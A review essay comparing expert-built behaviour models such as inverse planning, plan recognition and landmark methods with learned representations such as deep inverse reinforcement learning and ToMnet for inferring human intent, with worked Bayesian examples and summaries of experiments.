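# Learned Representations versus Expert-Built Models for Inferring Human Intent

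## What inferring intent involves, and which parts can be written or learned

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from their actions and words. People do this all the time. A driver who sees someone slow down at the kerb, for example, guesses that they mean to cross. Psychologists call the general skill theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others to explain and predict what they do. Machines that act around people need some version of this skill. A self-driving car has to anticipate pedestrians, a joystick-controlled robot arm can help its user only if it can tell which object they are reaching for, and a software assistant has to act on instructions that leave much of their purpose unstated.

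A computer can represent intent in several forms. The simplest is a goal, which is one state of the world to reach, such as being at the café. A reward function is richer. It gives every situation or action a number, so it can represent someone who wants coffee but would rather not cross a busy road to get it. A plan adds the sequence of steps. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) represented intent as the state a player wanted to reach next when their software was helping to land a simulated spacecraft, and as a reward function when they wanted to learn a person's preferences.

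Inferring what someone wants often requires knowing what they believe. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A machine that assumes the person knew about the closure will infer that they wanted something else, perhaps just the walk.

Nobody can observe intent directly, so inferring it from people's actions requires a behaviour model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a person with a given intent and given beliefs. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that a robot can use such a model both to infer what someone wants and to predict what they will do next. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call a model that reasons from mental states to actions a forward model, and one that reasons from actions back to mental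 states an inverse model.

### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning reverses the usual process of choosing actions to reach a goal. It infers the goal from observed actions by asking which goal would make them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave the idea its standard form in psychology in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. Two of the mazes differed only in whether the wall had a gap, and the dot took the same path around the wall in both. When there was a gap, people thought the dot was much less likely to be heading for the goal behind the wall, since it would have gone straight through. The inverse planning model's estimates shifted in the same way, because the model compares the dot's path with other paths it could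 have taken.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the artificial intelligence counterpart. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, whereas IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Steinhardt and Evans list IRL's inputs as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a record of what someone did. For a driver, these are the car's possible positions, the signals to the steering and brakes, the physics of the car, and a recording of an expert driving.

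In many versions of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as a car's speed. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a beginner's introduction, explains that writing a driver's reward by hand would mean deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, while IRL estimates the weights from recorded driving. In these versions, an expert still chooses the features.

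Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which later authors proved formally. Research on plan recognition is older. In the 1970s and 1980s it relied mostly on logic, checking whether the observed actions were necessary or sufficient for a goal. Probabilistic methods came later. Today inverse planning and IRL share most of their mathematics. Ho and Griffiths say the two differ in purpose: cognitive scientists want to explain how people infer so much from a few observations, whereas engineers usually have large sets of expert demonstrations to analyse.

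### Bayes' rule, Boltzmann rationality and a walker

Most inverse planning rests on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how likely each goal was before the person acted. The behaviour model provides the middle term, the likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be for a person with that goal. Multiplying the two for each goal, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the updated probability of each goal. The hypothesis space is the set of intents with a prior probability above zero.

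For the likelihood, the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is how good that action is for someone with the goal under consideration. The parameter β sets how reliably people pick the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows towards infinity they always choose the best (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

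For example, suppose a walker is midway between a café on the left and a library on the right, ten steps from each. The priors are equal, β is 1, and the value of a step is the negative of the distance remaining after it. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same kind of setup, with Q as the negative cost of reaching the goal.

The walker takes one step left. For someone who wants the café, a step left has a value of −9 and a step right has a value of −11, so the formula gives "left" a probability of e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻¹¹), or 0.88. For someone who wants the library, the values swap and "left" has a probability of 0.12. The step is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as probable if the walker wants the café. The odds in favor of the café rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, which is a probability of 0.88. A second step left multiplies the odds by e² again, to about 55:1, and raises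 the probability to 0.98.

The answer depends on the numbers put into the model. If β were 0.5, the first step would raise the café's probability only to 0.73, because a more erratic walker's steps are weaker evidence of the goal. If the library had started out four times as likely as the café, the same step would leave the café at 0.65. The model can also be used to predict the next step. With the original inputs, the chance of a second step left after the first is 0.79, which is the average of the chances under each goal, weighted by the goals' new probabilities.

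The Boltzmann formula comes from work in mathematical psychology on choices among distinct options, and it can predict badly when options are similar. Suppose two equally good routes lead to a destination, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of one half. If two more routes are added on the right that barely differ from the one already there, the left route's probability falls to one quarter. Bobu and colleagues tested this on people with a simple grid map. With the extra routes, 41% still went left, while the Boltzmann formula predicted 23%. Their alternative, which discounts options that resemble one another, predicted 47.5%, and the difference between that and the observed 41% is small enough to be chance in a group of 37.

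### The four parts of a behaviour model

Whoever set up the walker calculation assumed that there were two possible destinations, that distance was what mattered, that a step left moves the walker left, and that mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) separates a person's reward function from their model of the world and from the planning procedure that turns the two into actions. Splitting the reward function into the list of candidate goals and the features that describe them gives four parts, each of which an expert can write or a system can learn.

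| Part | What an expert would write | What a system could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | A list: café, library | Destinations from records of past trips, or candidates from a language model |
| Features that matter | Remaining distance, perhaps shade or traffic | Features that a neural network finds in street images |
| How the world responds to actions | "A step left moves the walker one step left" | Transitions from recordings, or the person's own beliefs about them |
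| How people err | The Boltzmann formula with β = 1, or a named bias | The value of β, or the whole planning procedure, from many choices |

Listing a person's possible goals involves judgement, even when the list is short. Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. They wrote three versions of the part of the model that describes goals. If a person has one fixed goal, the woman is behaving erratically. If goals can change, she has changed her mind. If a person can run an errand on the way to the final goal, she may have posted a letter. A list can also be too short. If it includes only a café and a library, the model will infer that someone walking to a bus stop is going to one of those two places. The problem is acute for open-ended requests in ordinary language, and *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) names dependence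 on hand-specified goals as a shared limitation of the Bayesian methods. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a few hypotheses for each scene before the Bayesian calculation starts.

**Features.** A robot carrying a mug of coffee might take into account the efficiency of its path, the tilt of the mug and the distance to the user's laptop. An expert can write down these three features. Alternatively, representation learning trains a system to find its own features in raw data, such as camera images. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) presents this as a way to reduce the need for feature engineering, the laborious design of inputs by hand. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed over 100 robotics papers and found drawbacks to both approaches. Experts cannot foresee every feature that will matter to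 a user, while networks learn coincidental patterns in their training data and then fail when conditions change. Both approaches require human effort, either to list features or to supply varied examples.

**How the world responds.** Modeling how the world responds to a person's actions is trivial for a pedestrian on a pavement, but not for a novice operating a machine, whose actions depend on what they *expect* the controls to do. Reddy and colleagues learned those expectations from data. They observed people performing tasks with known goals, then searched for the mistaken physics under which each person's actions would have been close to optimal. In a study with 12 players of a lunar landing game, the learned physics explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The method still needs people to supply the goals of the training tasks.

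**How people err.** The Boltzmann formula treats errors as noise, which should cancel out over many observations, but systematic errors do not. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. It would be wrong to infer that the student wanted to miss it. An expert who knows about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, can write it into the model. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to stand in for the person's planning, whatever biases it might have.

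### Write it, learn it, or combine the two

The first position is that experts should write all four parts as a hand-built domain model, using what is already known about people and the task. The second is that a learned intent model should get both the connection and its internal features from recorded behaviour or language. The third is that experts should write the overall structure, often Bayes' rule over a set of goals, and learned components should fill in whatever the experts cannot list or measure.

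Language models have changed the second and third positions in practice. A developer can now describe a scene to a language model and ask what the person wants, an approach that *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) contrasts with building an explicit mental model. A language model can also work inside a written structure. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the language model predicts what a human builder would do under each candidate goal, and a second step compares those predictions with what the builder did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list what two people sharing a burrito could have done instead, and to score each option for effort and interpersonal risk. It then uses a written formula to infer how close the two people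 are.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests all three kinds of model on a larger version of the walker problem. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 destinations and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. The written model uses the formula from the walker problem, plus a prior based on each pedestrian's earlier trips. The learned model is a neural network that is also given the earlier trips. The combined model is a similar network that first estimates the pedestrian's beliefs and desires, then uses those estimates and the current path to predict the destination. On patterns of false belief absent from training, the written model predicted the right destination 34% of the time at the halfway point, the learned model 26% and the combined model 34%. With the full path visible, the figures were 94%, 41% and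 52%.

The written model's late lead is due in large part to the simulator, which moves pedestrians along nearly the shortest path, as the formula assumes. Real pedestrians take less direct routes when, for example, they window-shop. The combined model also benefited from training data that included the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which no recording of a real street contains.

Much of the dispute between the three positions is therefore about what happens outside such a simulator. Part of it is about whether reading intent resembles perception, where learned features have done very well, and whether behaviour alone could ever single out the true intent (the question of identifiability). Other questions are practical, such as which models predict people's choices more accurately, how much data they need, and whether a person can inspect and correct them. The dispute also involves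 two kinds of bias. People have cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from what would best serve their own aims, and a model that ignores these will misread their intent. A model can also have a data bias, which is a distortion caused by whose behaviour or labels it was trained on.

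## The case for behaviour models written by experts

People usually act for reasons. Someone crosses the road because they want coffee and believe the café on the other side is open. Supporters of hand-built models argue that a model should represent such reasons explicitly, because behaviour follows from them even in situations that nobody has recorded. If roadworks block the walker's route to the café, an expert can change one fact in the model's map, and the model will predict a detour. A system that has learned only which way people usually turn at that corner would need recordings of people taking detours to make the same prediction.

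Baker and colleagues object that earlier probabilistic methods required someone to supply the probability of each action under each goal, or estimate it from a large dataset. A principle such as "people take efficient routes to their goals" generates these probabilities for any map. An early version of their model, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), could predict how an agent would act after the constraints around it changed. Researchers can use the same principle to answer "what if" questions, such as which way the dot in the maze would have gone if its goal had been the one behind the wall.

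Experts can write a behaviour model at several levels. The oldest systems store the behaviour itself, and later ones store rules from which a computer can derive it.

### Plan libraries

To build a plan library, experts write down the ways of achieving each goal and break each way into steps. In a kitchen, making breakfast might mean making toast or making cereal, and making toast means taking bread and using the toaster. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) describes these libraries as AND/OR graphs, in which AND nodes list steps that are all necessary and OR nodes list alternatives. To recognise a plan, the program looks for one in the library that could have produced the observed steps, much as a parser looks for a grammatical structure that could have produced the words of a sentence.

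Libraries suit settings with a limited number of standard procedures. Researchers have written them for kitchen activities, students' movements around a campus and attacks on computer servers, where the steps range from probing ports to downloading files. The program does no planning, because the experts have done it in advance. But the experts have to foresee every method and how methods might be combined. A person pursuing two goals at once may interleave the steps or use one step for both, and separate recipes for the two goals do not show which combinations would work.

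### Plan recognition as planning

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the recipes with a domain theory, which lists the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can then generate the recipes from this theory. The expert also supplies the starting situation and a list of candidate goals. A goal passes the test if at least one of the best plans for reaching it includes the observed actions. The best plans are usually those with the fewest actions.

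In one of their examples, someone is rearranging a tower of six lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. The observer sees the person take T off A, take R off E, and later pick T up from the table. A plan for TRAY can include all three moves and still be as short as possible. YEAR has no T, for instance, so picking T up again would be wasted effort. The three moves would also make a plan for YEAST longer than necessary, so TRAY is the only goal left.

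This test is too strict for real people, since a single wasted step can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), turned it into a matter of degree. For each goal G, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations O, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two determines the likelihood:

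Δ(G, O) = cost(G, fitting O) − cost(G, not fitting O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O)))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to whole plans instead of single steps. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior.

They illustrate it with a walker who takes a wandering path across a grid towards one of six goals. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. After six moves, the lowest-cost route to goal A costs 11.2 if it includes the observed path and 8.1 if it does not, a difference of about 3.2. For goal C the difference is only 0.8. With β set to 1, the path has a probability of 0.04 if the walker wants A and 0.30 if they want C, so with equal priors C is about seven and a half times as likely as A. The walker eventually reaches goal E, which by then has become the most probable. The 2009 test would have eliminated all six goals, because the path is not part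 of a shortest route to any of them.

Comparing with plans that do *not* fit the observations also separates goals that the earlier test could not. Suppose a person who can move only horizontally or vertically starts by going up. One possible goal is directly above them, and two others are above them to the left and right. A shortest route to any of the three can start with a step up, so all three pass the 2009 test. But someone heading for the goal directly above would have lost time by starting any other way, while someone heading for either of the others could have moved sideways towards it first without losing time. The step up is therefore stronger evidence for the goal directly above.

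The method must solve two planning problems per goal, which can be slow. In a block-stacking test with 20 possible words, where the program received half of the actions, an optimal planner took about 24 minutes per case and always ranked the true word first or tied for first. A greedy planner that stopped at its first plan took 53 seconds but did so in only 54% of cases. A third planner, which kept improving its plans for up to four minutes, was as accurate as the optimal one. In the much smaller campus problem, every planner took less than two seconds.

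The likelihood is also an approximation, because it considers only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although one quarter would be more natural. The method also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that both the person and the observer know the starting situation.

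### Landmarks

Landmark-based recognition avoids most of the planning. A landmark is a fact that has to become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the goal is to get through a locked door, for example, the door being unlocked is a landmark. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes a program that extracts landmarks for each candidate goal and counts how many the person has already achieved. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the program extracts only a subset that it can compute quickly. It does this once per problem and then only has to count.

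In their example, someone is building RED, BED or SAD from blocks, and the observer sees them lift E off A and put it on D. The program counts 6 of 10 landmarks as achieved for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so it chooses RED. But putting E on D is as much a part of building BED as of building RED. RED is ahead because the R block was already lying uncovered on the table. The score measures how nearly complete a goal is, which depends on the starting position as well as the person's choices. A second version, which gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share, also ranks RED first, with 0.58 against 0.44 for SAD and 0.42 for BED.

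Despite this crudeness, the method works well once it has enough evidence. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared the landmark method with four language models on four planning domains. The landmark method took about three seconds per problem. It included the true goal among its top choices 45% of the time when given 10% of the person's actions, and 99% of the time when given all of them. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, went from 47% to 79%. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B reached 97%, but took over a minute and a half per problem. With sparse evidence it scored 67%, higher than the landmark method, partly because it named about five goals at a time instead of one or two. All the language models received the expert-written domain theory in their instructions, so the comparison tests how well each system reasons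 with written knowledge, not whether anyone needs to write it.

### Bayesian inverse planning

The engineers who built these recognisers wanted to find the true goal, whereas Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether inverse planning reproduces people's guesses, including their mistakes. In their maze experiment, they told participants that the moving dots were aliens heading for different goals. Participants watched 99 clips, picked the most likely goal in each and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the probabilities from each model.

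Besides their three versions of the goal (fixed, changing, or with an errand on the way), they tested a shortcut that involves no planning over the whole path and takes the goal to be whatever the dot has just moved towards. The changing-goal model matched people best. When the dot ignored a gap in a wall, went round the wall, and then turned towards the goal behind it, people quickly switched their guess to that goal. The model also switched, inferring that the dot's goal had changed.

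The comparison favours the changing-goal model, because the fixed-goal model and the shortcut are special cases of it, with the chance of a change after each step set to zero and one respectively. It could therefore hardly fit worse than either. The evidence for it is that the best-fitting chance of a change was 0.25, well away from both extremes. People seem to use the history of the path, but give more weight to recent steps.

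Baker and colleagues' mazes had at most 153 squares, and for each goal their model computes the value of every move from every square, which becomes impractical in larger worlds. This version of the method also assumes that the dot knows the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) extended the method to infer what a person believes and can see, as well as what they want.

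### Writing human error into the model

Supporters of written models argue that many departures from rationality are regular enough to write down, which is their reply to the obvious objection that people are not rational. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

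One regularity is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. A simple version divides the reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. By this rule, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the money now. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait, but on the thirtieth day they switch to taking the $100.

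Evans and colleagues wrote models of two kinds of planner with this trait. A *naive* planner does not expect to change their mind, and a *sophisticated* one does. Suppose both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, and the shortest route to the café goes past the shop. The naive planner takes the short route and gives in on reaching the shop. The sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. A standard model has to treat both paths as noise. The new model computes how probable the path would be under every combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness. From the naive planner's path, it infers that, unless the person is erratic, they value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

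The model can also contradict a count of choices. In one test, a person chose doughnuts on two outings and took the long way to the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a version without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result shows that people do not simply count choices, but it does not establish that most people would infer a preference for the café.

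False beliefs enter the model in the same way. If a noodle shop has closed, a person who took the long route might have been heading there without knowing it had closed. Evans and colleagues asked participants to explain the paths in their own words, without telling them what the person knew or liked. For both paths, the three kinds of explanation that participants gave most often were also the three that the model rated highest. Mistaken beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

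*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) builds more ordinary failures into its model of a person. The simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, acts on that partial plan and then plans again. This person can plan badly by not looking far enough ahead, act wrongly by dropping a block, or get the goal itself wrong, for example by misspelling a word.

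In the first experiment, Doors, Keys and Gems, a character moves through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one clip, the character uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without having collected the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, the 18 participants whose answers counted recognised that the character wanted the red gem, even though it was now out of reach. The new model's estimates also favoured the red gem. The Boltzmann model's estimates shifted towards the yellow gem, because only that one could still be collected without a key. Across 16 clips, the new model's estimates correlated with the participants' average judgements at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

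The second experiment, Block Words, used lettered blocks and five possible words. When the character stacked "paer", the 27 participants inferred that it was trying to spell "pear", and so did the new model. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Overall, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' judgements. Modelling both planning and action errors did not help in every case, though. In the maze, simpler models did slightly better on clips that contained only slips of action, and in Block Words the Boltzmann model performed well on planning mistakes that took only a move or two to undo. Alanqary and colleagues tuned each model's settings to the same judgements they used to score it, although the new model kept its lead under most other settings.

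Planning only a few steps ahead also saves computation. A standard Boltzmann model needs a value for every possible state. Eight blocks have about 400,000 feasible arrangements, as Alanqary and colleagues note in a workshop version of the paper. Their method runs a few hundred simulated planners alongside the real behaviour and gives more weight to those whose actions match it.

| Method | What an expert supplies | What the computer has to do |
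|---|---|---|
| Plan library | Every recipe for every goal | Match observed steps to recipes |
| Plan recognition as planning | Actions and their effects, the starting situation, candidate goals and their priors | Solve two planning problems per goal |
| Landmarks | The same, without priors | Extract landmarks once per goal, then count |
| Inverse planning (Baker and colleagues) | A map, the cost of each move, and how goals can change | Value every move from every state, for each goal |
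| With discounting and false beliefs (Evans and colleagues) | Also the form of the bias and the range of possible beliefs | Repeat the planning for each combination of preference, belief and bias |
| With everyday mistakes (Alanqary and colleagues) | Also the kinds of mistake, and a rule of thumb that guides planning | Run several hundred short-sighted planners |

With the later methods, experts no longer have to list behaviours, but they have to write down more assumptions about psychology. If those assumptions are wrong, the inferences will be wrong too, no matter how good the planner is.

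### People seem to reason this way too

The best argument for the structure that experts write into these models is that people seem to use it themselves. People are better at inferring human intent than anything else known, and they often need only a single short observation. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that this ability appears before speech. Babies of six to twelve months who watch a simple shape move to a target expect it to keep taking the most efficient route, even after the obstacles change. They can also work out the surroundings, the action or the goal from the other two. They can have had little experience of purposeful shapes, so a general expectation that agents act efficiently explains this better than memory of similar scenes. Ho and Griffiths describe other experiments in which adults, children and infants weigh others' goals against the costs of their actions. Some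 researchers conclude that common-sense psychology is a "naïve utility calculus", which treats other people as seeking the most benefit for the least cost.

People may not do the full calculation every time. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) showed participants videos of actors reaching for one of 18 objects on a table and asked them to guess which. One model simulated the actor's body and calculated the least tiring way to reach each object. Simpler models extended the path of the wrist or picked the nearest object. The body model predicted participants' guesses slightly better early in the reach, when the hand was far from the target. The simpler models did increasingly well later in the reach. This is consistent with people reasoning about plans when they have little evidence and taking a shortcut when the answer is nearly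 obvious, though a small advantage in one task is weak evidence for it.

Human judgement also matters to this case because there is often nothing better to check inferences about intent against. A recorded path shows where someone went, but not whether they regretted going. Evans and colleagues therefore used the opinions of impartial observers as their standard, assuming that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations. They also named finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

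## The case for learning the representation instead

Supporters of learned models also start from the fact that people are very good at reading one another, but they draw a different lesson from it. If people can do this without knowing how, experts will struggle to write it down, and a system should find the relevant features for itself. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People recognise intent quickly, from cues such as gaze, posture, timing and wording.
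2. They cannot state the rules they use.
3. People cannot state the rules they use to see objects or hear words either, and in those fields features learned from data have displaced features designed by experts.
4. The same should therefore happen with intent.

This is an argument by analogy, so it could fail even if all its claims about people, vision and speech are true, and some of those claims need qualifying.

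### How fast people read intent, and from what

*Oscillatory Brain Responses Reflect Anticipation during Comprehension of Speech Acts* notes that people in conversation most often reply about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops, although producing even one word takes at least 600. Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply before the sentence is over, and by then they presumably have some idea of what the speaker is doing. The words alone often don't make this clear. "I have a car" could be an offer to help someone move or a way of turning down a lift.

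Tone of voice helps listeners infer a speaker's intent. *Instantaneous neural processing of communicative functions conveyed by speech prosody* (2022) compared listeners' brain activity when they heard the same sentences spoken as questions and as statements. The responses differed within about 100 milliseconds of the final word. The difference disappeared when listeners heard filtered recordings or musical sounds with matching acoustics, so pitch alone does not explain it.

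The evidence on whether people can read intentions from body movement is mixed. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, found that people could detect intentions from simple hand actions, and did better when the distinguishing features of a movement were stronger. In *Kinematic priming of action predictions* (2023), participants watched someone reach out and judged whether the person meant to pour or to drink. They picked up most, though not all, of the information in the movement. But *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021) reports that when the scenes looked more like everyday life, people did no better than chance, even when told to watch the arm and hand.

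Outside the laboratory, people also use the surroundings to infer intent. *Investigating the ability to read others' intentions using humanoid robots* gives the example of someone reaching for a drawer when there is a closed bottle of wine on the table. We guess that they want a bottle opener. We make that guess quickly, but it looks a lot like the reasoning in a written model, where the person wants wine, the bottle is closed, and an opener would solve the problem. Speed alone therefore does not show that intent recognition is a kind of perception. SocialGNN, a neural network that classifies the interactions of animated shapes from visual information alone, tests this more directly.

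### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi is the classic source for the claim that people cannot state their rules. He argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how, and can read moods from a face with only a vague idea of the signs they are using. Polanyi also noted that witnesses who cannot describe a face can still choose matching noses and mouths from a set of pictures. A learned model can use knowledge that people cannot put into words, because it needs examples from them and not their rules.

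Engineers met this problem when they built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, stored as if-then rules, to tasks such as diagnosing infections. They got the rules by interviewing specialists, who often found it hard to explain their own judgements. New cases then required exceptions, which required more interviews. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, identified this process as the field's main bottleneck, and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Anyone writing a plan library faces a version of this problem.

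Something similar seems true of skilled observers. The review *The visible face of intention* describes badminton research in which expert players predicted the depth of an opponent's stroke from movements before the racquet hit the shuttlecock. Less skilled players did not use these cues.

However, researchers may be able to find a rule that people cannot state. Cavallo and colleagues worked out which features their observers relied on by fitting decision trees, which are series of simple tests on measured quantities and are easy to write down. The researchers had to choose what to measure, but they could identify the features even though the observers could not explain themselves.

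People are also much better at giving reasons than at listing cues. Few could say which details of a walker's stride make them think she is in a hurry, but most could say why they think she is heading for the café. The explanations Evans and colleagues collected were reasons of this kind, and experts write such reasons into their models. The appeal to tacit knowledge is therefore more convincing for the step from raw signals to simple actions ("she is reaching for the cup") than for the step from actions to the beliefs and desires behind them.

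### What happened in vision and speech

Until about 2012, most image-recognition systems relied on features that experts had designed. One popular method, SIFT, described small patches of an image by the directions in which the brightness changed. Another, histograms of oriented gradients, did something similar over a larger window and became a standard way to find pedestrians. A learning algorithm then used these descriptions to sort images into categories.

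AlexNet, a neural network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, learned the descriptions as well, from 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used designed features. Within a few years, learned features had become standard in computer vision. Speech recognition changed at about the same time. The review *Representation Learning* cites a system in which a deep network replaced an older statistical model of speech sounds, reducing the share of wrong words on one benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same amount of training data.

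This part of the argument is true, though the winning networks still contained some expert knowledge. AlexNet's designers didn't write its features by hand, but they had it apply the same small filters all over the image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture.

### Labels for something hidden

The best objection to the analogy is that intent is harder to label than images. If ten people look at a photograph of a cat, nearly all of them will say "cat", and anyone who doubts it can look again. Intent is hidden, and people disagree about it. Suppose someone walks home past their former partner's house. They may sincerely say it was the quickest way, while their friends think they had another reason. A system trained on the friends' labels would learn what observers believe, while one trained on the walkers' own labels would learn what people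 are able and willing to report. The ImageNet competition could settle the matter in vision because it had an answer key, which most human intentions lack.

One reply is that a system does not need labels for intent if it learns to predict behaviour. Recordings of behaviour already include what the person did next, so each prediction can be checked without anyone labelling the data. If knowing someone's goal helps to predict their next step, a network that gets good at predicting steps should come to represent something like the goal. Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, also learns in this way. Researchers can sometimes get true labels for intent as well, by telling participants what to do, such as pour or drink.

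The reply works for prediction, but a model can predict what Evans and colleagues' smoker will do without representing the smoker's wish to quit. Such an omission hardly matters for a car that has to avoid a pedestrian, but it matters a great deal for an assistant that is supposed to help the smoker. The main learned methods of the 2010s show how much researchers could infer from behaviour and where behaviour alone was not enough.

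### A network in place of the weighted list

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features in earlier inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network. They kept the rest of a method called maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann idea to whole paths:

P(path | rewards) ∝ exp(sum of the rewards along the path)

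Training repeats five steps:

1. The network takes the features of each place on a map and gives the place a reward.
2. A planner works out how someone with those rewards would tend to move.
3. The program calculates how often that person would visit each place.
4. It subtracts these expected visits from the visits in the recorded behaviour.
5. It uses the difference to adjust the network's weights.

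If real walkers go through the park more often than the model expects, the adjustment raises the reward for places that resemble the park. For each weight, the adjustment is proportional to the following, added up over all places:

(recorded visits − expected visits) × (change in the place's reward per unit change in the weight)

With a weighted sum, the last term is the value of the feature, so the older method is a special case of the new one.

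Learned representations have an advantage when features interact. In one test, Binaryworld, every square of a grid is red or blue. A square is good if exactly four of the nine squares in and around it are blue, bad if exactly five are, and neutral otherwise. No weighted sum can represent this, because turning one more square blue may raise the reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. With 128 demonstrations, the network recovered the pattern accurately, while the older methods did not. In an easier test with smoother rewards, the network needed more demonstrations to do well than a rival method that assumes similar places have similar rewards.

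An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), used hand-designed features as the network's input and left learning them for future work. In the later version, the network received only a map of which object was on which square and had to learn that distances and neighbours mattered. It needed more demonstrations than with the designed features, but its performance approached the same level as the number of demonstrations grew. It could not have exceeded that level, because the researchers had used those same features to define the true reward. They expected learned features to help more with real images, where any hand-designed summary loses information.

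Even then, the network learned only the features and the reward. Experts still supplied the map, the effects of each move and the formula for human error. The demonstrations came from a simulated planner that took a random action 30% of the time, and human errors don't follow such a simple pattern.

### Learning what an agent is like

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) wanted to learn the behaviour model too, arguing that writing one by hand becomes increasingly intractable as agents and tasks grow more complex. Their system, ToMnet, has three neural networks. One turns recordings of an agent's past behaviour into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises what the agent is like. Another uses what the agent has done so far in the current situation to produce a second list, for its state of mind. The third uses both lists to predict the agent's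 next action, which object it will end up taking, and where it will go on the way. The researchers trained all three together by comparing the predictions with what the agents did.

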